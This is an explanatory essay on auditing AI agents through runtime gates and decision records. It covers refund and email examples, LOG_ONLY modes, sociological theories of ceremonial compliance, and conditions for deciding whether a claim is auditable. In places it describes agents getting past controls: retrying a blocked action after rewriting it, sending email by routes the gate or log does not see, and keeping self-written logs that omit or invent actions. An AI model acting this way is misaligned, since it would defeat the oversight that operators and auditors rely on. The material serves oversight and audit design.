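# Keeping automated decisions auditable without reducing governance to paperwork

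## Runtime gates, the records they leave and the people who check them

A runtime gate is a check that allows, blocks or escalates a particular action before it takes effect. Banks run such checks on card payments and trades. Software firms have recently begun to apply them to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that can send emails, query databases or move money. The gate may be a line of code that compares an amount with a limit, a second language model, or a person who clicks a button.

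Most gates also keep records. A decision record is a gate's entry for one decision: the request, the rules applied, their version, the outcome and the authority for it. An audit trail is the linked set of decision records and related documents that lets someone reconstruct a sequence of events. An auditor is anyone who checks a decision afterwards without having taken part in it, including internal audit, an outside firm, a regulator or a court. Auditors usually arrive weeks or years later, so the gate's records limit what they can find out. A full log can also give false comfort when people take it as proof that the control works.

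### A refund of 450 dollars

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent refund customers up to 500 dollars on its own but wants a person to approve anything larger. A customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent tries to refund 450 dollars. It does this by making a tool call, a structured message that names the software to use (the refund tool) and gives it arguments (the order number and the amount).

The agent is the requester. An enforcement point, typically a proxy or a wrapper around the refund tool, intercepts and holds the agent's call. It sends a description of the call to a decision point, a service that checks it against the shop's rules and returns an answer. The enforcement point then acts on that answer, and an entry is added to the log. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells such a gate. Its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that the gate sits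 outside the agent's code, so security staff can change the rules without changing the agent.

*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) defines a common format for the exchange between the two points. *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (Jordan, 2026) announced its adoption by the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. A request names a subject (the agent), an action (issue a refund, with the amount as a property), a resource (the order) and, optionally, a context such as the time. The answer is true or false and can include reasons. If it is false, the enforcement point must block the action.

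True and false cover "allow" and "deny" but leave no separate value for "ask a human". A shop using this format would have to express that outcome as a refusal with a note attached, as the standard's example does when a stronger login is needed. Other designs make it a separate outcome. The decision point that Shaw (2026) tested in *No Decision Without a Record* returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason for the extra outcome: some actions are lawful but consequential enough that a person should look first, and the log should then hold the person's decision alongside the agent's proposal. The shop's gate allows the refund at 450 dollars, but at 700 it would hold the call until a supervisor had answered.

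### What a log of events leaves out

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary distinguishes between an *audit log* and an *audit trail*, which people often treat as the same thing. An audit log is any chronological record of system activities. The glossary's most demanding definition of an audit trail also requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from inception to results.

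A bare event log of the refund meets only the looser definition. It might read "14:02, refund tool, order 8841, 450 dollars, success". Real logs look much like this. Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, printed the entries that the AWS gate wrote during a test with refunds. They contain a timestamp, the tool name, the amount, some identifiers and a success message. An auditor can tell from them that money moved, but not whether anything checked the refund first. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls such a log a transcript, "a record of the event without a record of the control path".

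The table fills in both kinds of record for the refund, with invented values.

| What an auditor may ask | Event log | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Refund of 450 dollars on order 8841, success | Request to refund 450 dollars on order 8841 |
| Which rule ran? | No entry | Refund limit: allow if the amount is below 500 |
| In which version? | No entry | Version 7 |
| On what data? | The amount | The amount, the order total, earlier refunds to this customer |
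| With what outcome, on whose authority? | No entry | Allow, under a standing permission from the head of customer service |
| Did any refund bypass the gate? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The rule's version matters because small differences in wording decide cases. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which explains the language customers use to write rules for its gate, uses a refund rule as its example. The stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500 that the requirement allows. An auditor whose record contains only the words "refund limit" cannot tell which of the two the gate applied, and if someone has since corrected the code, the current copy will mislead the auditor.

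The data behind a decision go stale in the same way. If the rule also depends on how much the customer has already received this month, the record must hold that figure as it stood at 14:02. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, this widely used open-source decision point records an identifier for each decision, the policy revision, the input, the result and any data the policy fetched from outside while it ran. Operators can erase sensitive fields such as passwords, and the entry then lists the erased fields, so an auditor at least knows they are missing.

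Other designs record less, such as the gate in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It logs the matching rule and a fingerprint that identifies the exact version of the whole rule set. It also logs the names of the attributes it considered, but not their values. In the shop's case, it would log "amount" but not the 450. An auditor could establish which rules were in force but could not work through the decision without the values. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with the example of a database call logged without its query. The log shows that the call was made, but nobody can recover from it what the agent did.

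Reading entries one at a time also hides sequences of actions. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the email and gets approval on the second attempt. Similarly, if the shop's agent requests a refund of 900 dollars, is refused, and then makes two refunds of 450, a reviewer who reads either refund's record alone will find nothing wrong.

### Who reads the records, and for what

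Internal auditors work for the shop, but not for the team that runs the gate. They need to know whether the gate follows the shop's policy, preferably before anyone outside the shop asks.

Outside auditors need evidence that will support a formal opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* has auditors test whether a control over financial reporting would achieve its purpose if competent people operated it as prescribed (design effectiveness) and whether it actually operates that way (operating effectiveness). A well-designed 500-dollar limit can still fail in operation because someone switched it off in June. The standard also ranks tests by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from asking staff, through watching them and reading documents, up to performing the control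 again. Reading a log counts as reading documents, so even a very good log ordinarily provides weaker evidence than performing the control again.

Regulators look for breaches of law across many decisions and often many firms. Agents can make this work harder. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that complicated, multi-step agent reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain.

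A court may care most about when a record was written. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, draws on US administrative law, where judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. That doctrine binds public bodies and not shops, but a shop's gate should also write its record at the time of the decision, because a reader cannot distinguish an explanation written after the complaint from a rationalisation. It is still unsettled how strictly US federal courts will test machine-generated evidence before they admit it. A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the existing reliability standard for expert testimony, but according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the responsible committee sent it back for further study in June 2026.

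The person affected wants to know what happened in their own case. In a dispute between a customer and the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a company making automated decisions must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". If the gate refuses a customer a refund, she needs the rule that blocked it, the facts it used and a way to dispute them. The shop's general refund policy would help her little.

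Brandes sums up these needs as four things a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the decision, bound it, re-derive it and challenge it. Bounding, the least familiar of these, means seeing what the outcome may be relied on for. The gate's "allow" establishes that 450 is below the limit, but not whether the lamp was broken. Brandes is discussing decisions that take judgement, like the supervisor's on a 700-dollar refund. He also requires that what the record states be true, which no one can confirm by inspecting the record alone. In his tests, false records passed every automatic check.

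### Record, reconstruction and effect

It is worth asking separately whether a gate leaves a record, whether someone can reconstruct the decision from that record, and whether the gate changed what happened. A good answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for a good answer to another.

An intact log can still be missing decisions. A log has integrity if nobody can alter or remove existing entries without detection, and it is complete if it records every decision the gate made. Shaw illustrates the difference with a refund of 450 dollars. The gate allows the refund and the money goes out, but the database then crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the refund. The remaining entries, each cryptographically linked to the one before, still pass every integrity check. Operators can also leave decisions out deliberately, since Open Policy Agent lets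 them write rules that drop whole classes of decisions from the log, including every request that the gate allowed.

Coverage is the share of relevant actions that passed through the gate. The system studied in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) can catch an agent's actions at four front ends, including a wrapper around the tool and a proxy on outgoing network traffic. A refund that reaches the payment system by another route never comes to the gate for a decision, so the log can be an intact and complete record of the gate's decisions and still omit that refund. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log reveals an event that was never written to it. The remedy is an independent record, written by a system that the audited system does not control. For refunds, an auditor can match the payment processor's monthly statement line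 by line against the gate's log.

Reconstruction means working out from records what the gate decided, on what inputs, under which rules and by whose authority. Where a necessary field is missing, Nian and colleagues treat compliance as undecidable, a result distinct from both "complied" and "violated". An auditor can test a reconstruction by replay, which means running the same gate again on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same decision. A fixed rule should return the same answer every time if the auditor has the right version and all the data, but a language model may not. Replay also doesn't reveal a faulty rule, because the gate will repeat the fault. For example, the AWS teaching rule will again refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars, which confirms the record but doesn't show that the rule departs from the stated requirement.

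A gate can leave a usable record of its decision and still have no effect on the action. Kanno showed this in December 2025 with a test on a preview of the AWS product. The refund limit was 1,000 dollars, and Kanno had set the gate to LOG_ONLY mode. The test script requested refunds of 500 and 2,000 dollars, and both went through. Their entries in the event log differed only in the amounts and identifiers. Only a separate trace, which Kanno had to switch on, showed that the gate had decided DENY on the larger refund because no rule permitted it. The trace names the set of rules but not their version, so the reconstruction is imperfect. Shaw's system does record the policy version in its "observe" mode, along with the input and the result of every rule. When the rules deny a call, the system marks the decision as DENY and the effective decision as ALLOW, and the call runs.

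AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* sensibly recommends such a mode for trying out a new rule on live traffic before enforcing it. It becomes a problem if nobody switches it off, or if an auditor checks the wrong setting. AWS has two settings with the same name, one for each rule and one for the whole set, and the setting for the whole set takes precedence. A list of rules can therefore show the refund limit as active while the gate blocks nothing. Meanwhile, the chart of policy decisions over time on Kanno's dashboard still counted the denials.

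## Why records can multiply while control weakens

A gate in LOG_ONLY mode, like the one Kanno tested, writes records without stopping anything. Kanno set it up that way on purpose, but sociologists have argued since the 1970s that organisations often reach a similar state without planning to, because a control can be worth having for the impression it makes, regardless of its effect on the work. Their theories were not about AI agents, but they help explain how a shop could keep a flawless log of refund approvals for years while the approvals prevented no bad refunds.

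### Controls as a source of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, pointed out that much of the research on real organisations had found rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings did not fit the older view, which goes back to Max Weber, that organisations have charts, policies and procedures because these are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work.

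Meyer and Rowan proposed another reason for formal structure. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation looks like. An organisation with the expected parts gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the parts work. They call these shared beliefs "myths" because people accept them without checking whether they improve results. No Smoking signs, for example, protect a firm against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Firms also commission econometric analyses that "no one may read, understand, or believe". These still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they acted prudently. A shop could use a log of approvals in the same way after a bad refund.

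Procedures that an organisation adopts for show tend to fit the work badly because they are too general for particular cases. Close inspection would expose the misfit, so the organisation decouples, keeping the formal structure while letting the work proceed independently of it. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid data on results. Hospitals, according to Meyer and Rowan, try to ignore information on cure rates. The organisation relies instead on a "logic of confidence", the assumption that everyone is doing their job competently and in good faith. Because inspection threatens that assumption, Meyer and Rowan expect such organisations to minimise inspection and turn what remains into ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government departments cooperate because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value.

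Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and suggested ways to test it, but they took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall. Trust may get better work out of people than surveillance would. They also expected the effect to vary with how easily outsiders can judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, but it is much harder to discredit a school's graduates. In a refund gate, anyone can check whether 450 is less than 500, but it is hard to establish whether a supervisor thought about a 700-dollar claim before she approved it. If the theory is right, the human approval should become ceremonial sooner than the arithmetic check.

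### Two kinds of decoupling

Pressure for accountability has grown since 1977, and organisations now find it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that the usual view of decoupling as a gap between policy and practice has therefore hidden a more common and more consequential kind, a gap between means and ends.

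To reduce fraud, a shop may require a supervisor to approve large refunds. If she gives her team her password and they approve their own requests, the practice no longer matches the policy. She might instead follow the policy and decide on every request herself, but if her screen shows only an order number and an amount, she cannot spot a false claim, so her approvals do nothing to reduce fraud.

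An auditor who tests operating effectiveness has a fair chance of finding the shared password. The uninformative screen is a design fault, which someone can find only by working out how approval would reduce fraud and then checking whether it does. Bromley and Powell discuss organisations that monitor and evaluate activities even when the link between the activity and its goal is unclear. They expect these organisations to develop more complex internal structures, reform constantly and divert resources from their core goals. The shop might end up with a refund compliance officer, a new approval form every year and fewer people answering customers.

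Neither gap requires bad faith. Some cases do look deliberate, such as the companies in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) that formally adopted share buyback plans and then did not carry them out. But *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012), which drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations, found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could simply emerge. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* (Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen, 2024) disputes the standard assumption that policymakers themselves want what they ask for, since some may expect only ceremonial adoption. An auditor therefore learns more from checking whether staff followed the procedure and whether it had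 its intended effect than from asking whether anyone meant to deceive.

### Organisations that make themselves auditable

Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to avoid inspection, but Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described organisations that constantly prepare for it. His 1997 book *The Audit Society* traced how auditing and performance measurement spread through the public sector, mainly in the United Kingdom, after the political changes of the early 1980s.

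*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) summarises a 1994 essay in which Power observed that auditors had moved from examining an organisation's work to examining its own system for monitoring that work. To pass, an organisation needs such a system, with records an auditor can follow, and it starts to arrange its work to produce them. The records take up staff time and managers' attention. Eventually people treat good records as good performance, and a clean audit becomes weak evidence about the service itself. Power thought that auditors and regulators could both accept this because the public expects more assurance than an audit gives. Auditors can charge for that expectation, and regulators can point to the audits as proof of supervision.

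This explains the adoption of auditing better than its persistence. Doctors and academics complained loudly about the new reporting, yet it kept growing, often beyond what anyone required. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019; final version 2021) sets out a mechanism for this persistence.

The process begins when staff produce what Power calls primary traces, which are simplified, standardised entries such as a tick on a checklist or a score on a questionnaire. The organisation adds these up into accounts of its performance. As people repeat the work, they become disposed to produce more traces. Facticity, Power's term for seeming to be a plain fact about the world, links the accounts to this disposition. He distinguishes it from accuracy because even a false number can acquire it.

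Staff feel a push against the traces, which seem crude beside the work they represent, and a pull towards them, because figures simplify a complicated job and bring recognition. (Power invites academic readers to consider how they feel about their citation counts.) The balance shifts over three stages:

- **Adoption.** People comply because they must. They criticise the accounts openly and may evade them.
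- **Routine.** Systems grow up around the traces, and resistance becomes costly. Critics now try to improve the measures instead of rejecting them.
- **Amplification.** The accounts seem natural. People produce traces out of habit and carry the practice into new areas, whether or not it works.

Power illustrates the stages with a stylised story. A chief executive emails a university researcher to say that her work helped him change how he manages his company. She is proud of the email but does nothing with it. Then her university has to report on the impact of its research outside academia, and her dean presses her to build a case study around the email. She thinks the exercise is crude, but external evaluators give her case study the highest score, the dean congratulates her, and colleagues start asking her for advice. The first email was a by-product of useful work, but by the end she is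 asking users of her research for such emails and editing them for possible inspection.

According to Power, people in her position also learn a general habit of building audit trails. Even if impact case studies failed or were replaced, she would still be inclined to build a trail the next time someone asked for proof of performance.

Code writes most of the entries at a software gate. Since code can't form habits, any disposition would have to form in the people around the gate, such as the supervisor who types a reason for each approval or the manager who reports the number of approvals to the board. Power leaves the effect of digital technology open. He suggests that blockchain could turn traceability into an end in itself, while big data might make conventional accounts of performance redundant. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), he later called for research on how the thesis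 must change as accounting, security and surveillance blur into one another.

### Where the effect is stronger or weaker

In the model, people who produce traces continuously should move through the stages faster, while those who report only occasionally may stall at grudging compliance. Power adds four conditions, stated as testable propositions.

People resist record-keeping less when it fits their existing work. Airline pilots accept pre-flight checklists because pilots normally design them and because each tick records a real safety check. A demand that is foreign to the work, as research impact was for many academics, meets more resistance and may produce entries that don't reflect any real activity. Experience outside work should also weaken resistance, since people who rate restaurants and track their own health are used to scoring things in daily life.

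People who fear blame keep more detailed files than anyone has asked for, in case they need them. When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposed new duties on US companies after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the companies and their advisers documented internal controls far beyond the formal requirements. A shop that lets software pay out its money has similar reasons to over-document.

The last condition is the influence of the specialists who run the reporting. Risk managers and compliance officers often have senior executives as clients, and their audit trails spread. Power's contrasting example is a diversity officer whose job is limited to a half-day training session each year and whose only records may be attendance certificates.

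The pilots' checklists meet Power's conditions for a strong effect, and they are also useful. A strong habit of keeping records therefore does not show whether the records have displaced the work.

### What a trail can make visible

Power draws a milder conclusion from the model than readers of his earlier work might expect. He argues that fairness, sustainability and safety affect an organisation's daily routine only once someone turns them into tasks and measures. A measure may crowd out the value it is meant to capture, but without one the value may get no attention at all. He describes such values as always "at risk", whereas critics of auditing had described them as subverted. His source for this idea is the sociologist Philip Selznick, who saw it as a leader's task to protect an organisation's values from its own procedures.

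Sarbanes-Oxley is again Power's main example. Companies at first treated the law defensively, as a box-ticking exercise. Over time, he argues, the paperwork created a new class of facts about internal controls and made those controls publicly visible. Similarly, student satisfaction scores may distort teaching, but they also give students' experience some weight in decisions.

A refund log could do the same for the shop. Perhaps nobody knew how often the agent tried to exceed its limit before the gate was added. With a monthly count of refusals, the head of customer service can argue for a different limit or a better agent. But the team could also report the count with pride and never examine it.

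### What the critics found

Maltby objected to the thesis partly because Power had declined to define "audit" and so treated financial, medical and quality audits as one phenomenon. She also found his history thin and said it left out people who wanted audits and used them. In the Oldham cotton companies of the mid-19th century, for instance, small shareholders did the auditing themselves and relied on the audited accounts, which the local newspapers printed. Even an audit that its subject pays for can reveal unwelcome facts, as Ernst & Young's did in 1997 when it disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam.

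Power wrote in 2003 that research should concentrate on the negative consequences of auditing. Maltby's most damaging point is that someone who looks only for failures cannot learn how often auditing works. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. Maltby quotes Christopher Hood and colleagues, who used the phrase about Power's thesis after studying public management in eight countries. By her account, they found that the role of audit had declined there. She also suspects that the whole complaint comes from experts who resent being accountable. That may be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether the audits are any good.

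Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, addresses three weaknesses that critics had raised: the focus on the United Kingdom, the tendency to sample on the dependent variable, and the lack of a mechanism. He offers the audit-trail model as an answer, and it does supply a mechanism. Power supports the model with theory, earlier studies and a story he calls stylised, so it can help with the sampling problem only indirectly, by giving researchers propositions to test on successes as well as failures. The model makes it plausible that records can multiply while control weakens, but gives no estimate of how often this happens.

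### When courts accept the procedure as proof

Courts may fail to see through a hollow procedure because judges learn what compliance looks like from the organisations they judge. In *When organizations rule* (2011), the US sociologist Lauren Edelman, with Krieger and other colleagues, called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from inside the organisations it regulates. They studied employment discrimination, where employers set up grievance procedures, staff evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These structures become symbols of fair management and compliance within the organisation. Judges then come to share this view and treat the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer obeyed the law.

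*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examines the effects of courts' deference to employers' policies and offers it as a new explanation for employers' advantage over employees in federal discrimination cases. An employee may have a good complaint about how she was treated, while the court gives weight to a policy against such treatment.

Meyer and Rowan listed the courts' definitions of negligence and prudence among the forces that make organisations adopt formal structures. Edelman's work adds that these structures also shape those definitions. If a court accepted the existence of an approval step alone as proof of care, a shop would have little legal reason to check whether its supervisor could detect a false claim. This depends on what the court requires, and a general policy would not have satisfied the Court of Justice of the EU in the Dun &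 Bradstreet case.

### Signs of a working record

These theories suggest things that an outsider can look for. The table applies them to the shop's refund log.

| Question | Working record | Hollow record |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone read it? | People outside the gate's team open entries between audits and ask about them | Staff open it only to prepare for an audit |
| Has it ever changed an outcome? | An entry has led to a reversed refund, a corrected rule or a replaced agent | Every review ends in approval and the rules stay as they are |
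| Does it agree with an independent record? | Staff compare it with the payment processor's statement and trace the differences | Nobody compares them, or the differences stay unexplained |
| Does it contain bad news? | It includes overrides, errors and claims that later proved false | It counts approvals and completed reviews |

Each sign can mislead. An access log shows that someone opened a file, but not that they read it, so a question or objection from that person is better evidence. A count of refusals proves little on its own, as Kanno's dashboard showed. A gate that has never refused anything may be useless, or it may never have received a bad request. The shop can find out with a seeded test, in which it puts a known bad case through the gate to see whether the gate catches it.

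Comparing two records works only if they have separate origins. Two reports from the same database will match even when the database is wrong. Inconsistencies between a company's reports about the same decisions at least reveal a problem, and researchers can look for them in the EU's database of content moderation. Even when records with separate origins match, they don't show that a payment was justified. If the shop refunds 450 dollars for a lamp that was never broken, its log and the processor's statement will still match. To learn whether the approvals prevent such refunds, the shop has to follow up on a sample of claims after paying them.

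## A document agent's emails: what a record must contain to settle a claim

Comparing two records helps only if the auditor knows which claim the comparison tests, and firms often state their controls too loosely for that. Zhao illustrates this with a constructed case in which a firm's document agent summarises the files in a folder and emails documents to people. The firm's stated control is that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, after a confirmation in its chat window, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The mail gateway, a server that all the firm's external email must pass through, logs the delivery. The firm's authorisation server, which issues and records permissions, has no record of a permission covering the email. Whether a person approved it depends on what counts as approval, which the firm has not defined.

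### Rewriting the claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable when someone has fixed four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four. Zhao's conditions come from assurance engagements, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion on someone else's statement. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for these engagements, the accountant checks whether suitable criteria and evidence exist before accepting the job.

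The rewritten claim is that, in March 2026, all the agent's emails to people outside the firm complied with version 3 of policy P-7 if they carried attachments. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant, a permission that the authorisation server issues and logs. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and grants the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for one recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

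Three logs are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own, the authorisation server writes the grant log, and the gateway writes the delivery log. The delivery log serves as the independent record because the team that runs the agent doesn't control the gateway.

The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one email in scope broke P-7. Where the breach is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
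- Supported, if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one complied.
- Undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor names the missing record.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it covers only emails with attachments, although an agent can also disclose a client's secrets in the body of a message. It is also stricter, since a click in the chat window no longer counts as approval. The firm could therefore pass on P-7 even if its original statement is false, or fail even if that statement is true in the everyday sense. An auditor should publish the rewritten claim next to the verdict, or readers will apply the verdict to the original statement.

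### Five states of the evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states of evidence, A to E. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lists the tools it may use and includes an approval step. The configuration allows the agent to email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. But it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true. A vendor who answers a question about approvals with a screenshot of the settings page supplies this kind of evidence.

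In State B, three logs have matching records of email tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the authorisation server logged that the user Alvarez had approved grant g-5531 for a particular recipient and attachment hash. The agent logged the email three seconds later, with the same grant number. A second after that, the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email therefore met P-7, but the auditor cannot decide the March claim before matching every other delivery in the same way.

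State C concerns tx-23, the email to the press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email. That absence contradicts the March claim, whatever the other records contain. The finding about Alvarez is only that the chat interface logged a confirmation under that account. Alvarez may have intended to send the email.

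In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and has no identifier linking it to the other logs. The firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The verdict on this email is undecidable because the lost log may have contained a grant. Zhao would report the loss as a separate finding. Even so, the firm gets a better verdict from a lost log than from one that shows a breach, and Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to settle a claim.

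In State E, the agent's log carries valid signatures and passes its integrity check, but it lists only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, so it is a violation if the agent sent it. Because the claim covers only the agent's emails, the verdict on this one is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

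None of the five states supports the March claim. Nothing in the case stopped tx-23, because the gateway delivered emails without checking for a grant. Zhao recommends that the gateway check for one before delivery, which would make it a runtime gate as well as a source of evidence.

### Three conditions for support

Zhao proves, under a simple model, that an auditor can support a claim of this kind only if the evidence meets three conditions. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records.

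The proofs rest on one lemma. If two possible histories of March leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, an auditor who sees only those records must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so an auditor who never errs has to answer "undecidable".

**Coverage by an independent record.** Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows only approved emails. If the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out, the log would be the same but the claim would be false, so by the lemma the auditor cannot support the claim. The proof assumes that the unapproved email could also escape every independent record. If all external email has to pass through the gateway, that assumption fails and the auditor may be able to support the claim. The auditor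 therefore has to test whether the agent can reach the outside world by another route, such as a webmail site.

To settle whether an email was approved, a record kept independently of the agent must show that a person approved this specific attachment for this specific recipient. If only the agent recorded the approval, its log could read the same even if nobody had approved anything. A server entry showing only that Alvarez approved "an email" would also be insufficient, because she might have approved a different one. The proof assumes that the agent's log can contain an approval nobody gave, but that an approval in the server's log came from the holder of the signed-in account. The second assumption fails when a supervisor shares her password, like the one in the refund shop, and the grant log shows no sign of the problem.

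The log must be complete as well as unaltered. If an email was never logged, the signatures and the hash chain that links the entries remain valid, as in Shaw's example of the lost refund record. The firm can lodge a checkpoint of the chain with an outsider, which exposes later rewriting but not the original omission. As with coverage, the proof assumes that the missing email left no independent record. Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Making a gate record all its own decisions is a separate engineering problem.

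Those planted fabrications also show that the model is generous in assuming the agent never invents an action. Without that assumption, the three impossibility results would still hold, because the auditor would only have more possible histories to rule out. But contradictions would be harder to establish. For tx-23, the gateway proves the delivery, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to conclude that the agent sent it, rather than a person using its account.

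The model also assumes that the writers are independent. In the email case, all three logs come from departments of one firm, and a manager with power over those departments could make the logs agree. The conditions are necessary under the model but not sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on a running agent. Testing it would mean planting known violations, deleting fields or whole logs, re-signing what remained and counting the wrong verdicts.

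### The fields behind a verdict

The method builds on work by Nian and colleagues on what an auditor needs to judge a single action. In their account, a defensible finding identifies the action, its context, the verdict under a stated policy, the party responsible and how the supporting record is protected. Each part depends on a different property of the records, and these five properties are their dimensions of auditability. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the document agent.

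| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main measures | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record, and share of necessary fields in each entry | The log shows an email without its recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows, and how much is missing | A blocked first attempt does not appear |
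| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide | The log has no field for the grant |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | The log names the agent but not Alvarez |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures | An administrator can edit old entries unnoticed |

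If the agent did send all four emails in State E, its log covers three of the four relevant actions, or 75%. An auditor can calculate this only with the gateway's log, which shows the total of four. Nian and colleagues call a system auditable when it reaches a chosen threshold on each dimension, but they give no guidance on setting the thresholds. A claim about every email requires a coverage threshold of 100%, because the one missing email may be the violation.

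A single missing field can also make a whole class of policies undecidable. For example, P-7 refers to the attachment's hash. If none of the logs has a field for the hash, an auditor cannot show that any email complied, however many entries they contain. This follows from the definition of decidability, which requires the records to supply every field the policy needs.

Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep. It is also too strong if taken literally. If a complete grant log contains no grants for March, every external email with an attachment that month broke P-7, and the auditor can establish this without hashes. The missing field always prevents a finding of compliance, but it prevents a finding of violation only when the violation depends on that field.

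### What the draft standards require

Standards bodies are still working out which fields to require. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents should obtain and use permissions under OAuth, a common framework for letting software act on people's behalf. Kasselman and colleagues wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. An IETF working group adopted it, and by September 2026 they had a successor draft under the group's name. The successor is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

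The July version of the draft sets a minimum for audit logs:

- the agent's identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the decision
- a time and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

A log could meet this minimum for tx-23 by recording only that doc-agent, acting for Alvarez, asked to send an email and received permission. The entry would omit the recipient and the attachment, so nobody could tell from it whether the email met P-7. According to Zhao, the September draft has the same gap. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks from the non-profit OWASP, does call for logging arguments such as the recipient.

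Kasselman and colleagues are stricter about approval. The agent must tie a confirmation in its own interface to a grant from the authorisation server, because the confirmation alone does not count as authorisation. They suggest sending a push notification to the user's phone so that approval happens outside the agent, though they admit that mid-task confirmations may need further design work. Zhao's treatment of tx-23 relies on this distinction between confirmation and authorisation. The draft leaves policies on which actions need a grant to each organisation, so the rule that every external email with an attachment needs one comes from P-7.

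NIST's draft documentation templates (AI 300-1) cover only datasets and models, so they have no field for an approval gate. A completed template therefore may not be enough to support a firm's claim that the deployed agent is the one it documented. A firm may also cite an evaluation as proof that its agent detects excessive permissions, but NIST's draft on evaluation (AI 200-2) warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for the ability being tested.

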